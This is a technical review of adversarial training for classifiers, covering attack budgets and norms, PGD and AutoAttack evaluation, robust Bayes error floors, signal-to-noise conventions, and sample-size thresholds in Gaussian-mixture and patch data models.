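# Sample size and signal-to-noise thresholds for robust generalisation under adversarial training

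## Adversarial training, robust error and the data models used to study them

Adversarial training aims to make a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as cats and dogs, withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its answers match the labels on n training examples. Adversarial training first alters each example in the way that most increases the current model's error, and then trains on the altered version. Success on the training examples does not always carry over to new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified all the training images correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. The paper also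 proves, for a simple data model, that robustness can need far more training examples than ordinary accuracy does.

Theorists study this gap on artificial data, where they can set the number of examples, the strength of the class signal and the amount of noise. In several such settings, models go from failing on attacked test inputs to succeeding as these quantities change over a narrow range. Researchers call this change a threshold or a phase transition, but they define those terms differently and measure signal against noise on different scales.

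### Adversarial examples and the attack budget

NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, describes an adversarial example as a modified test input that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) makes "resembles" precise. For an input x that the model classifies correctly, an adversarial example is any valid input x′ within distance ε of x that the model puts in a different class. ε is the attack budget.

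A budget is meaningful only with a stated norm, the rule for measuring distance. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. On a 28-by-28-pixel image, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker shift all 784 pixels by 0.1 each, which gives an ℓ2 length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

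Conventions for the budget also vary. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that cut an image into patches, and it applies the budget τ to each patch separately. An attacker who moves all 16 patches of an input by τ therefore moves the whole input by an ℓ2 distance of 4τ.

Most of this work also assumes a white-box attacker, one with full knowledge of the model. This is a strong assumption, and its purpose, according to NIST, is to test a system against the worst case.

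### Clean error and robust error

Clean error is the probability that the model misclassifies a fresh, unaltered input. Robust error is the probability that some allowed change causes a mistake. For a classifier f and an input x with true label y:

clean error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error = P[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

Robust error is never lower than clean error, because the adversary's budget always allows leaving the input unchanged. Many papers report accuracy, which is one minus the error. With two equally common classes, a robust error of 1/2 is complete failure, because a classifier that gives the same answer for every input is immune to attack and wrong half the time.

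Studies of thresholds usually fix ε and count mistakes. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of how data affect robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) describe an alternative, which is to find the smallest change to each input that produces an adversarial example. They use "robust generalisation" to mean satisfactory predictions in the face of adversarial examples, while in the work on thresholds it means low robust error on new data.

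### Training as a contest between two optimisations

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. On n training examples, adversarial training seeks

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖Δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

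The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the change Δᵢ to each example that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for parameters that keep this worst-case loss small. In practice the two alternate. The algorithm attacks the examples using the current parameters, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on the attacked examples, and then attacks again, because the old perturbations may no longer be the worst.

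The worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do, so such a step might not reduce the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does if the loss function is smooth and the inner maximum is found exactly. Training neural networks meets neither condition, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the adversarial training loss fell steadily.

Training usually stops when the loss reaches a small target L₀, such as the 0.01 used by Zhang and colleagues. A low value of the formula above shows only that the model resists attacks on the n training examples.

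The inner maximisation has an exact solution for linear classifiers, which predict the sign of a weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩. An ℓ∞ attacker does the most damage by shifting every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the correct class's score, which reduces that score by ε‖w‖₁. An ℓ2 attacker does the most damage by shifting x a distance ε parallel to w, which reduces the score by ε‖w‖₂. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, use the general form of this identity to remove the inner maximisation. Theorems about linear classifiers can therefore use the true robust error, whereas experiments on neural networks have to search for the worst perturbation and may not find it.

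### Finding the perturbation: PGD and APGD

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, still describes as a standard tool for evaluating robustness. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which small change to each coordinate raises the loss fastest. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD repeats the update

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

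Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which resets any coordinate that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation whose ℓ2 norm exceeds the budget. The search usually begins at a random point within the budget, and careful evaluators run it several times. Durgule takes 20 steps of size 0.25ε from each of three random starts and keeps the worst outcome for each image.

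Measured robust error depends on how thoroughly the attack searches for adversarial perturbations. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a single gradient step, it kept 56.1% accuracy. With the same network and perturbation budget, accuracy fell to 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Measured robust error is therefore a lower bound on the true robust error, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

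It is harder to tell how far the bound lies below the true value. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. They acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. Croce and Hein later showed that PGD can fail badly on some defences, for example when the gradient shrinks to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow.

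They traced part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and designed Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size automatically. APGD starts with large steps of 2ε to explore the whole allowed region, and each step keeps some of the previous step's motion. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

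Across 43 models with ℓ∞ budgets, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 when both used the standard cross-entropy loss. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.00% under APGD against 54.84% under the strongest single variant. Combining attacks that fail in different ways brings a larger benefit. Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two other attacks in a package called AutoAttack, which lowered the robust accuracy of 13 published models to more than ten percentage points below the reported values. AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, an online benchmark that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) relies on.

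### Two artificial data models

Nobody can say exactly which part of a real photograph is signal and which is noise, so most of the theory uses one of two artificial data models. Both have two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1.

In the Gaussian mixture, each input is

x = yμ + noise

where μ is a fixed vector of d coordinates and the noise adds an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The data form two round clouds centred on μ and −μ. Take d = 100, σ = 1 and μ = (0.3, 0.3, …, 0.3), a vector of length 3. No single coordinate reveals much, since a signal of 0.3 sits under noise of size 1. A classifier that knows μ can pool all hundred, however, and its clean error is only 0.13%. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1, or an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, raises that to 2.3%. A trained classifier does not know μ and has to estimate it from n noisy examples, which is where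 sample size enters.

The patch model represents an image in which one region shows the object and the rest is background. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which each input has two patches of d coordinates. One patch is yμ, and the other is Gaussian noise orthogonal to μ, so it contains no information about the class. With d = 3 and μ = (2, 0, 0), an example from class −1 could consist of the patches (−2, 0, 0) and (0, 0.4, −1.1).

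Zhang and colleagues extend this to one signal patch and M − 1 noise patches, and give the two classes orthogonal signal vectors. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) drops the orthogonality requirement and flips some of the labels at random.

The data models differ in their lowest possible clean error. The classes in a Gaussian mixture overlap, so some clean error is unavoidable. In the patch model without flipped labels, the signal patch is free of noise, so the lowest possible clean error is zero. But when d exceeds n, a model can fit the training set using each example's individual noise instead of the signal, and its predictions on new inputs are then no better than random guesses.

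### Signal-to-noise ratio and its conversions

The patch-model papers define the signal-to-noise ratio as

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

The numerator is the length of the signal, and the denominator is the typical length of a noise vector. The squared length of a noise vector is a sum of d terms that average σ² each, and for large d this sum stays close to σ²d. The formula includes only one noise patch. The 16-patch data of Zhang and colleagues has 15, so the combined noise is about 3.9 times as long as the denominator.

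Work on Gaussian mixtures tends to leave out the √d. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, take the distance between the two class centres in units of noise, which is 2‖μ‖/σ when the noise is equal in all directions. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi keep ‖μ‖/σ within fixed limits as d grows. The same data then receive quite different numbers, as the example with ‖μ‖ = 3 and σ = 1 shows:

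| Definition | Used by | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖μ‖/(σ√d) | Cao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| ‖μ‖/σ | Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi | 3 | 3 |
| 2‖μ‖/σ | Dan and colleagues | 6 | 6 |

The SNR in the last row is 2√d times the SNR in the first. At d = 100, values of 0.3 in the first row and 6 in the last therefore describe the same mixture, in which a classifier that knows μ errs 0.13% of the time. The error is this small, even though 0.3 looks low, because only the noise along μ, which has standard deviation σ, affects the classifier's predictions.

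Squaring the SNR and multiplying by n gives n·SNR² = (n/d) × (‖μ‖/σ)², where n/d is the sampling ratio δ, the number of training examples per input dimension. If ‖μ‖/σ is fixed, a condition on n·SNR² is therefore a condition on δ.

### Order notation and the meanings of "phase transition"

Many theorems in this field are stated in order notation, which drops constant factors. A quantity A is O(B) if, once the problem is large enough, A is at most some constant times B. It is Ω(B) if it is at least some positive constant times B, and Θ(B) if both hold. With a tilde over the letter, the notation also drops logarithmic factors. Dan and colleagues write Ω for the two-sided relation that most others write as Θ.

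The condition n·SNR² = Ω(1) means that n·SNR² stays above some positive constant c that does not depend on n or d. Halving the SNR therefore quadruples the minimum n. The minimum itself depends on c, which the condition does not specify. At an SNR of 0.1, n must be at least 100c, which is 10 examples if c is 0.1 and 5,000 if c is 50.

In its strictest sense, "phase transition" refers to a limit theorem in which the probability of some event jumps from 0 to 1 at an exact location as n and d grow together. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, prove such a theorem for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, without an attacker. They hold the ratio of features to examples fixed and derive an explicit curve. The probability that the best-fitting coefficients exist tends to 1 on one side of the curve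 and to 0 on the other. The threshold in such a theorem has no unspecified constant, although the change is gradual at any finite size.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove a threshold theorem for adversarial training. It locates a jump in the probability that some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed perturbation. This event concerns only the training set, and robust error on new data need not jump at the same threshold.

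Other authors use the phrase for a scaling condition. Cao and colleagues describe a "sharp phase transition" for ordinary training on the patch model. They prove that test loss is low when one combination of n and SNR is large, and high when it is small. Both statements ignore constants and logarithms, and their diagram shows a grey band between the two regions, which the theory does not cover. Some scaling conditions have been shown only to be sufficient. Zhang and colleagues prove that n·SNR² = Ω(1), together with a limit on the attack budget and some technical assumptions, is enough for low robust error. Their result leaves open what happens when the condition on n·SNR² fails.

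Finally, researchers read some boundaries off a plot. Zhang and colleagues train models over a grid of sample sizes and SNRs, colour each cell by its test accuracy, and report a clear boundary between the regions of high and low accuracy. Unlike a scaling condition, a plotted boundary has a definite position, but that position depends on the attack, the loss at which training stops and the accuracy that counts as success. It is also subject to sampling error. On their synthetic data, each cell's accuracy is measured on 100 test inputs, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

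## The attack size beyond which no amount of data helps

More training examples help a model estimate the class signal, but they do not weaken the attacker. If an attacker can make inputs from two classes identical, even a classifier built with exact knowledge of the data distribution must get some of them wrong. The lowest robust error any classifier can reach is called the robust Bayes error. It depends on the distribution and the attack budget ε, not on the number of training examples n, so when it is high, no amount of data can make the robust error low.

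### Pairs of inputs that the attacker can merge

The floor exists because an attacker can sometimes move an input from each class to the same point. A classifier gives that point a single label, so it gets at most one of the two inputs right. With a norm budget of ε, the attacker can do this whenever the inputs lie within 2ε of each other, by moving each one half the distance.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this observation into an exact formula for two equally common classes. Pair each input of one class with an input of the other. A pair costs 0 if the attacker can merge it and 1 if not. Let C be the lowest average cost over all possible pairings. Then

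lowest possible robust error = (1 − C)/2

Suppose that each class has 100 equally likely inputs and that the attacker can merge at most 30 non-overlapping pairs. C is then 0.7, and the formula gives an error of 15%, or 30 mistakes among 200 inputs, one for each merged pair. The theorem also guarantees that some classifier attains this error. Finding the pairing that minimises C is a standard problem called optimal transport.

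### The attacker's problem for two Gaussian classes

For the Gaussian mixture, the best pairing has a simple form. The attacker picks one vector z within the budget, subtracts it from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. The result is another Gaussian mixture with the same noise, but with centres at μ − z and −(μ − z). If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, no classifier can have an error below Φ(−‖μ − z‖₂/σ) on the shifted data, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Robust error counts the worst allowed change to each input, so it is at least as high as the error under this particular shift. The attacker therefore wants the centres as close together as possible:

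minimise ‖μ − z‖₂ subject to ‖z‖ ≤ ε

The constraint uses the attack's norm, while the objective uses the ℓ2 norm because the noise is isotropic. For noise with a general covariance matrix Σ, the objective becomes (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z). Both versions are convex, so a computer can solve them reliably.

Let z* be the solution. The best defence is the linear classifier with weights w = μ − z*, or Σ⁻¹(μ − z*) in the general case. An attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by at most ε times a norm of w, and z* is a perturbation that achieves this maximum. The average score of class +1 under attack is therefore ⟨w, μ − z*⟩ = ‖w‖₂², and the noise in the score has standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The robust error is Φ(−‖w‖₂/σ), which equals the lower bound, so no neural network of any size can beat this linear classifier on such data.

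Dan and colleagues restate the result through the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between the shifted centres in units of noise:

AdvSNR = r = 2‖μ − z*‖₂/σ, and lowest robust error = Φ(−r/2)

Without an attack, AdvSNR is the ordinary ratio 2‖μ‖₂/σ. A trained classifier's error exceeds Φ(−r/2) by an amount that shrinks roughly as d/n. Most networks train on cross-entropy loss instead of the error rate, but Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) prove in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* that the same shift and linear direction are optimal for that loss too.

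### The same signal strength, with and without robustness

Under an ℓ2 attack on round noise, the attacker moves the centres straight towards each other, and r = 2(‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ. The floor rises smoothly with ε and reaches 50%, which is complete failure, when ε = ‖μ‖₂. In the earlier example with ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and σ = 1, the floor is 0.13% without an attack, 16% at ε = 2 and 50% at ε = 3. When the signal is larger relative to the noise, more of the rise happens near the end of the range. With ‖μ‖₂ = 30 and σ = 1, the floor is still only 0.13% at ε = 27, so nearly all of the rise happens over the last tenth of the range.

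An ℓ∞ attack depends on how the signal is spread over the coordinates. Dan and colleagues illustrate this with two mixtures in d dimensions. Both have σ = 1 and face an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d:

- In the first, μ = (6/√d)·(1, 1, …, 1), so every coordinate carries a little of the signal.
- In the second, μ = (6, 0, …, 0), so one coordinate carries all of it.

Both signals have length 6, so both mixtures have an ordinary ratio of 12 and a lowest clean error of about 10⁻⁹. In the first mixture, the attacker can shift every coordinate by 6/√d, which moves both centres to the origin, so AdvSNR is 0 and the best robust error is 1/2. In the second mixture, the attacker can shorten the only useful coordinate from 6 to 6 − 6/√d. The best robust error is Φ(−(6 − 6/√d)), which is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at d = 100 and approaches Φ(−6) as d grows. Dan and colleagues give this limit as about 10⁻⁸, although the exact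 value is closer to 10⁻⁹.

When the noise is isotropic and the attack is ℓ∞, the attacker shrinks each entry of μ towards zero by ε and erases any entry smaller than ε in magnitude. The optimal robust classifier gives no weight to the erased coordinates, even though they would help on clean data. Suppose the signal has one entry of 3 and a hundred entries of 0.3, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The best classifier for clean data uses all 101 coordinates and has a clean error of 0.001%, but its robust error is 36%. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a higher clean error, 0.13%, but a robust error of 0.6%. More data would not improve the first classifier, because its weights already equal the true μ.

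Unequal noise has a similar effect under an ℓ2 attack. The optimal weights are (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and λ grows with the budget. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) uses this formula to study a simplified transformer that receives clean labelled examples in its prompt and must classify an attacked input. After adversarial pretraining on many Gaussian tasks, a sufficiently deep model approaches the robust Bayes error on new tasks as the number of prompt examples grows, but after standard pretraining it does not, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Kumano assumes throughout that the ℓ2 budget is smaller than ‖μ‖₂, since a larger one would let the attacker cancel the signal completely.

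Outside the Gaussian mixture, the error floor need not have a closed form, but error due to lack of data can still be separated from error due to the attack. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) splits the excess over the best clean error into a part that a better classifier could remove and an irreducible part. The irreducible part arises because inputs near a classifier's decision boundary are open to attack, and a classifier could avoid having a boundary only by giving every input the same answer, which would be wrong on one side. The paper identifies an attack radius, dependent on n, well above which the error due to the attack dominates.

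### The limit in the patch model

Zhang and colleagues give the two orthogonal signal vectors of their patch model, μ₊ and μ₋, the same length ‖μ‖. They prove that every classifier has a robust error of at least 0.25 once the ℓ2 budget per patch reaches ‖μ‖.

A short calculation from the definition of their data model gives a stronger result. The midpoint between the signals is m = (μ₊ + μ₋)/2. Because the signals are orthogonal, the distance between them is √2·‖μ‖, and each lies at half that distance from m:

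‖μ₊ − m‖ = ‖μ₋ − m‖ = ‖μ‖/√2 ≈ 0.71‖μ‖

At this budget, the attacker can replace either signal with m and leave the noise patches unchanged. The noise has the same distribution in both classes, so the attacked input contains no information about its label. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 1/2. This result is not a theorem in the paper, but it is consistent with the paper's theorem, which gives a smaller error at a larger budget.

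When the attack budget is below 0.71‖μ‖, a classifier that knows the two signals can choose the one nearer to the signal patch. No allowed perturbation moves the patch past the halfway line, so the robust error is zero. The lowest achievable robust error jumps from 0 to 1/2 at this budget, whereas in the Gaussian mixture it rises smoothly. The position of the jump depends on the angle between the signals. If they are μ and −μ, as in the version of Cao and colleagues, the midpoint is the origin and the jump occurs at ‖μ‖.

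Zhang and colleagues guarantee low robust error for attack budgets up to O(‖μ‖) when the data are good enough. Because of this limit, the constant in O(‖μ‖) must be below 0.71. Their main experiments use a budget of 0.05‖μ‖, which is far below the limit.

### Where the limit lies for image data

Nobody knows the true distribution of images, but the pairing formula also works on a finite set of them. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They computed the distance between every pair of images from opposite classes, marked pairs within 2ε as mergeable, and found the one-to-one pairing with the most mergeable pairs.

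For ℓ∞ attacks on pixel values between 0 and 1, the floor on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero until ε = 0.5, where the attacker can move any two images to their midpoint and the floor is therefore 1/2. On CIFAR-10, the floor became positive only above 0.2. The usual budgets, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, are below these limits, and the CIFAR-10 budget is more than six times smaller than its limit.

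Under ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training stopped converging well before the limit, at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that too many attacked images lie close to the class boundary at those budgets. But the floor reaches 1/2 at a much larger ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, so overlap between the classes cannot fully explain the failure on CIFAR-10.

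Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification …*, extended the calculation to all ten classes and the full training sets. With more than two classes, the attacker may be able to merge three or more images at one point, which makes the exact floor expensive to compute. They therefore bounded it from above and below, and found that the bounds nearly met at small budgets. They compared the floor with the best models whose robustness comes with a mathematical guarantee:

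| Data | ℓ2 budget | Lowest possible error on the training set | Error of the best certified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 80% |

Ordinary adversarial training also left error well above the lowest possible level. On a three-class CIFAR-10 task (planes, birds and ships), it could not bring the error much below 60% at an attack size where the minimum was near zero.

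These zeros show that some classifier could get every training image right under attack, but not that the same is possible for new images. A finite sample contains fewer near-collisions than the distribution it comes from, so its floor is, on average, too low. This underestimate can be very large in high dimensions. In a Gaussian mixture with d = 10,000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖₂ = 3, an ℓ2 budget of 3 makes the two classes identical, so the true floor is 1/2. But two random inputs from opposite classes are about 141 apart, so a calculation on a few thousand samples would give a floor of zero until the budget was close to 70. The usual image budgets lie below every limit computed so far, but the limit for the true distribution of images remains unknown.

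### A transition at much smaller attacks

An attack can change the behaviour of adversarial training long before it makes the classes indistinguishable. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, look for the budget ε* at which adversarial training stops resembling ordinary training. They prove their main result for linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The data follow

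y = ⟨θ₀, x⟩ + noise

Here x has d independent standard normal coordinates, the noise has constant variance, and the length of the true coefficient vector θ₀ stays within fixed limits. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget. The theorem places ε* at the order of √(d/n):

- If ε is much smaller than √(d/n), clean and adversarial training follow nearly the same path from a zero start. At every step, the difference between their coefficients is negligible compared with the random error in the final clean estimate.
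- If ε is much larger and d/n tends to zero, the two estimates end up further apart than random error can explain.
- If ε is much larger and d/n does not tend to zero, the attack overwhelms the signal. The adversarially trained coefficients shrink to zero, and the model predicts zero for every input.

The threshold ε* is of order √(d/n) because of random error in the clean estimate. With n examples, that estimate misses θ₀ by about √(d/n), while a small attack shifts it by an amount proportional to ε. The shift can be distinguished from the random error only once it is larger. More data reduce that error, so ε* falls as n grows. Xing and colleagues point out that a large sample also brings adversarial training closer to its own correct solution, so the fall in ε* does not mean that more data do harm.

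The paper describes this "phase transition" as an asymptotic order, not an exact point like a melting temperature. In simulations with n = 100 and d of 2, 5 and 10, statistical tests began to detect a difference between the two kinds of training when ε was close to ε*.

The coefficients of two neural networks are hard to compare directly, so Xing and colleagues use the training loss for images. They prove that, in linear regression, the transition also appears in this loss, when the attack raises it by an amount comparable to the gap between clean training loss and clean test loss. For networks, they therefore define ε* as the largest attack budget at which the adversarial training loss is no higher than the test loss of a cleanly trained model. On CIFAR-10, the clean test loss was 0.184. The adversarial training loss was 0.180 at a budget of 0.5/255 and 0.215 at 1/255, so ε* is about 0.5/255.

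| Data | Network | n | ε* (ℓ∞) | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 10,000 | 3.3/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 50,000 | 0.5/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet34-10 | 50,000 | 1.1/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 25,000 | 4.0/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 50,000 | 1.0/255 | 8/255 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | PreActResNet18 | 50,000 | 4.9/255 | 8/255 |
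| MNIST | small network, 16 hidden units | 50,000 | 26.1/255 | 76.5/255 |
| MNIST | small network, 128 hidden units | 50,000 | 48.0/255 | 76.5/255 |

All the commonly used attack budgets are above ε*. Training also behaved worse above ε*. On CIFAR-10, the gap between adversarial training loss and test loss widened little late in training at budgets up to 1/255, but markedly at larger ones. When adversarial training used a single gradient step per attack, which takes less compute, robust accuracy collapsed to almost zero at 8/255 with 50,000 images and at 12/255 with 10,000, both well above the corresponding ε*.

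In the image results, ε* falls as n grows, as the theorem predicts, but not by the predicted amount. Under the √(d/n) rule, five times as much data should divide ε* by about 2.2, but on CIFAR-10 it fell by a factor of 6.6. Xing and colleagues suggest that limited network capacity contributes, because a larger attacked training set is harder to fit. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is 16 times the ε* of the standard network, but less than a sixth of the budget at which Bhagoji and colleagues first found overlap between their two classes.

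## How many samples robustness needs in a Gaussian mixture

When the attack budget is below the limits described above, a robust classifier exists, but an algorithm still has to find it from n noisy examples. Schmidt and colleagues calculated how many examples this takes in the Gaussian mixture under ℓ∞ attacks. They set the signal's length to ‖μ‖₂ = √d, as when every coordinate of μ is 1 or −1. In their setting, one example is enough for clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as √d.

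### One example for clean accuracy, about √d for robustness

Suppose a learner uses a single labelled example as its weight vector, w = yx. With d = 10⁶ and σ = d^(1/4) ≈ 32, each coordinate of w has a signal of size 1 and noise of size about 32, but most of the noise cancels when the classifier sums over a million coordinates. On a new input, the score of the correct class has mean ⟨w, μ⟩ ≈ d and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂ ≈ σ²√d. The clean error is therefore about Φ(−√d/σ²), which depends only on the ratio of σ to d^(1/4). It is 16% at σ = d^(1/4) and 1% at σ = 0.66·d^(1/4). The theorem guarantees a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability, whenever σ is below a fixed multiple of d^(1/4).

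For robustness, the paper has one theorem on how many examples are enough and another on how many are necessary:

- Let w be the average of the n vectors yᵢxᵢ. If σ is below a fixed multiple of d^(1/4) and ε is at most 1/4, this classifier has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, once n ≥ c·ε²√d. For budgets below d^(−1/4)/4, a single example is enough.
- If σ is a fixed multiple of d^(1/4) and n ≤ c′·ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost complete failure. The expectation includes an average over μ, whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables.

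The two conditions differ by a factor of log d and by their constants. Both describe how sample size scales, but their constants are too loose to locate a boundary between success and failure. The proofs give c = 64 for σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32 and c′ = 1/8 for σ = d^(1/4). With d = 10⁶ and ε = 1/4, the first theorem guarantees success with 4,000 examples, while the second rules it out only for fewer than 0.57 examples.

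The gap in sample size remains when the baseline is n₀ examples rather than one. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) rescale the noise to σ² = √(n₀d), so that n₀ labelled examples give a clean error of at most one third. Robustness then takes about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many examples.

### Why one shift defeats every learner

The lower bound applies to neural networks of any size and algorithms with unlimited computing time. Its proof assumes μ is random and derives what can be inferred about it from the training data.

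Let z̄ be the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of μ given the training data is a Gaussian centred on

m = n/(σ² + n) · z̄

When n is much smaller than σ², the vector m is much shorter than μ, because so few examples provide little information about any one coordinate. Given the training data, new inputs from classes +1 and −1 follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, centred on m and −m respectively.

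The attacker now subtracts m from every input of class +1 and adds m to every input of class −1. Both distributions move to the origin and become identical, so any classifier built from these training data is wrong half the time on average. This shift is within the budget if no coordinate of m exceeds ε in magnitude. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of about √n/σ, and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that in magnitude. The shift therefore fits within the budget when n is below the order of ε²σ²/log d. Substituting σ² ≈ √d gives the theorem.

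This attacker needs only the training data, not the true μ or the learner's classifier. The same shift works on all new inputs of a class and against all algorithms, much as adversarial examples often transfer between neural networks. The bound also applies to an adversary who moves the class means rather than individual inputs.

Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons the bound might not apply to real data. The noise in images may be much smaller than the theorem assumes. An algorithm may also use prior knowledge about μ, so it would not have to work for most possible means. Convolutional layers already build some knowledge about images into a network, and they suggest that adding more could improve robustness.

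### Binary inputs and thresholding

The extra factor of √d in sample size depends on the shape of the data as well as on the attack. To show this, Schmidt and colleagues analyse a second model, the Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1. Each class has a template, θ for class +1 and −θ for class −1, and each coordinate of an input matches its class's template with probability 1/2 + τ.

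Without an attack, the Bernoulli model behaves like the Gaussian mixture. One example is enough for a clean error of at most 1% if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). At d = 10⁶, τ = 0.039 is enough, which means each coordinate matches the template only 53.9% of the time.

Linear classifiers again perform poorly under an ℓ∞ attack. Even with the ideal weights θ, the average score of the correct class is only 2τd, and the attacker can lower it by εd. Beyond a budget of 3τ, here about 0.12, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, regardless of how many examples it learns from. At smaller budgets, a linear learner needs at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples. The relevant budgets are of order d^(−1/4), so this is again about √d examples, up to the log factor.

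The problem disappears when a non-linear step replaces each coordinate by its sign before the linear classifier is applied. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot turn a +1 into a negative number or a −1 into a positive one, so thresholding restores the original input exactly. The robust error then equals the clean error, and one example is enough for both. Thresholding also reduced the data needed on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

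No such trick exists for the Gaussian mixture, because the lower bound covers every non-linear classifier. Two data distributions can therefore be equally easy to learn without an attack but differ by a factor of about √d in the number of samples they need under attack.

### The robust error of the averaging classifier

The order of magnitude ε²√d does not show how quickly robust error falls as n grows. For the averaging classifier, an exact formula does. On a clean input, the score of the correct class under any linear classifier w is a normal variable with mean ⟨w, μ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The attacker lowers this score by ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm, the largest value of ⟨w, z⟩ over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1. As before, this is ‖w‖₁ for an ℓ∞ attack and ‖w‖₂ for an ℓ2 attack. The classifier fails when the lowered score is negative, so

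robust error = Φ( (ε‖w‖* − ⟨w, μ⟩) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

Dan and colleagues use this formula for noise with any covariance matrix. For the averaging classifier, w = μ + (σ/√n)·g, where g is a vector of d independent standard normal variables. In high dimensions the two norms and the inner product hardly vary between training sets, so using their expected values in the formula gives an accurate estimate of the error for each n.

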